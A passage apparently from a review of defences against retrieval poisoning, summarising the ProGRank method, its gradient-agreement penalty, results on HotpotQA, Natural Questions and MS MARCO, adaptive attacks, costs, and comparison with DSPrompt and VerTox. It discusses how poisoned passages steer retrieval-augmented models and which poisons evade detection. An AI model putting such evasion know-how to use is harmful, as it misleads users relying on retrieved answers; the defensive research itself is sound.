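Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, try to detect the fragility of optimised poisons when a query arrives, instead of training it away. ProGRank works on text. It encodes each query and candidate passage 20 times, each time randomly switching off some of the passage's tokens and parts of the encoder. In every run it computes the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity score with respect to a small set of the encoder's parameters. Over $R$ runs, it then measures how well the gradients agree:

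$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\big\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \|g_r\|^2}}$$

The penalty, $-\log \mathrm{Rep}$, is zero when two runs give the same gradient (Rep = 1) and 0.35 when they give gradients of equal length at right angles (Rep = 0.71). The idea is that a poison whose score depends on a few fragile tokens will react very differently when one of them disappears. ProGRank subtracts this penalty and a second one for runs that deviate strongly from the average, then reorders the candidates.

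A gate is meant to concentrate the penalties on high-scoring candidates, but it probably has little effect. It applies $\sigma$ to the difference between a passage's cosine similarity and a reference value. A passage 0.3 above the reference gets a weight of 0.57, and one 0.3 below it gets 0.43, so low-scoring passages are weighted almost the same as high-scoring ones.

ProGRank cut the average success rate of three attacks from 88% to 1% on HotpotQA, from 68% to 0% on Natural Questions and from 80% to 3% on MS MARCO. Yin and colleagues also report attacks aimed at evading their own defence, which Liu, Lai and colleagues do not. These attacks succeeded in 2% to 5% of cases, but the paper doesn't describe how the attacker optimised against the penalties, so it is hard to judge how thorough they were.

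ProGRank can worsen results when there is no attack. On HotpotQA, the F1 score fell from 0.44 to 0.30. It also fell slightly on MS MARCO, but exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. The tests used 100 queries per dataset and only 50 genuine passages per query, so they were much smaller in scale than a search over millions of documents.

DSPrompt computes its gradients once, during training, whereas ProGRank needs 1,000 gradient computations per query for 50 passages, and a query took 4.73 seconds in all. ProGRank could still be easier to maintain, because an operator who replaces the retriever doesn't have to train new prompts or encode the collection again for the defence. Both defences depend on poisons being fragile, so neither offers much protection against fluent false documents like those of *VerTox*.
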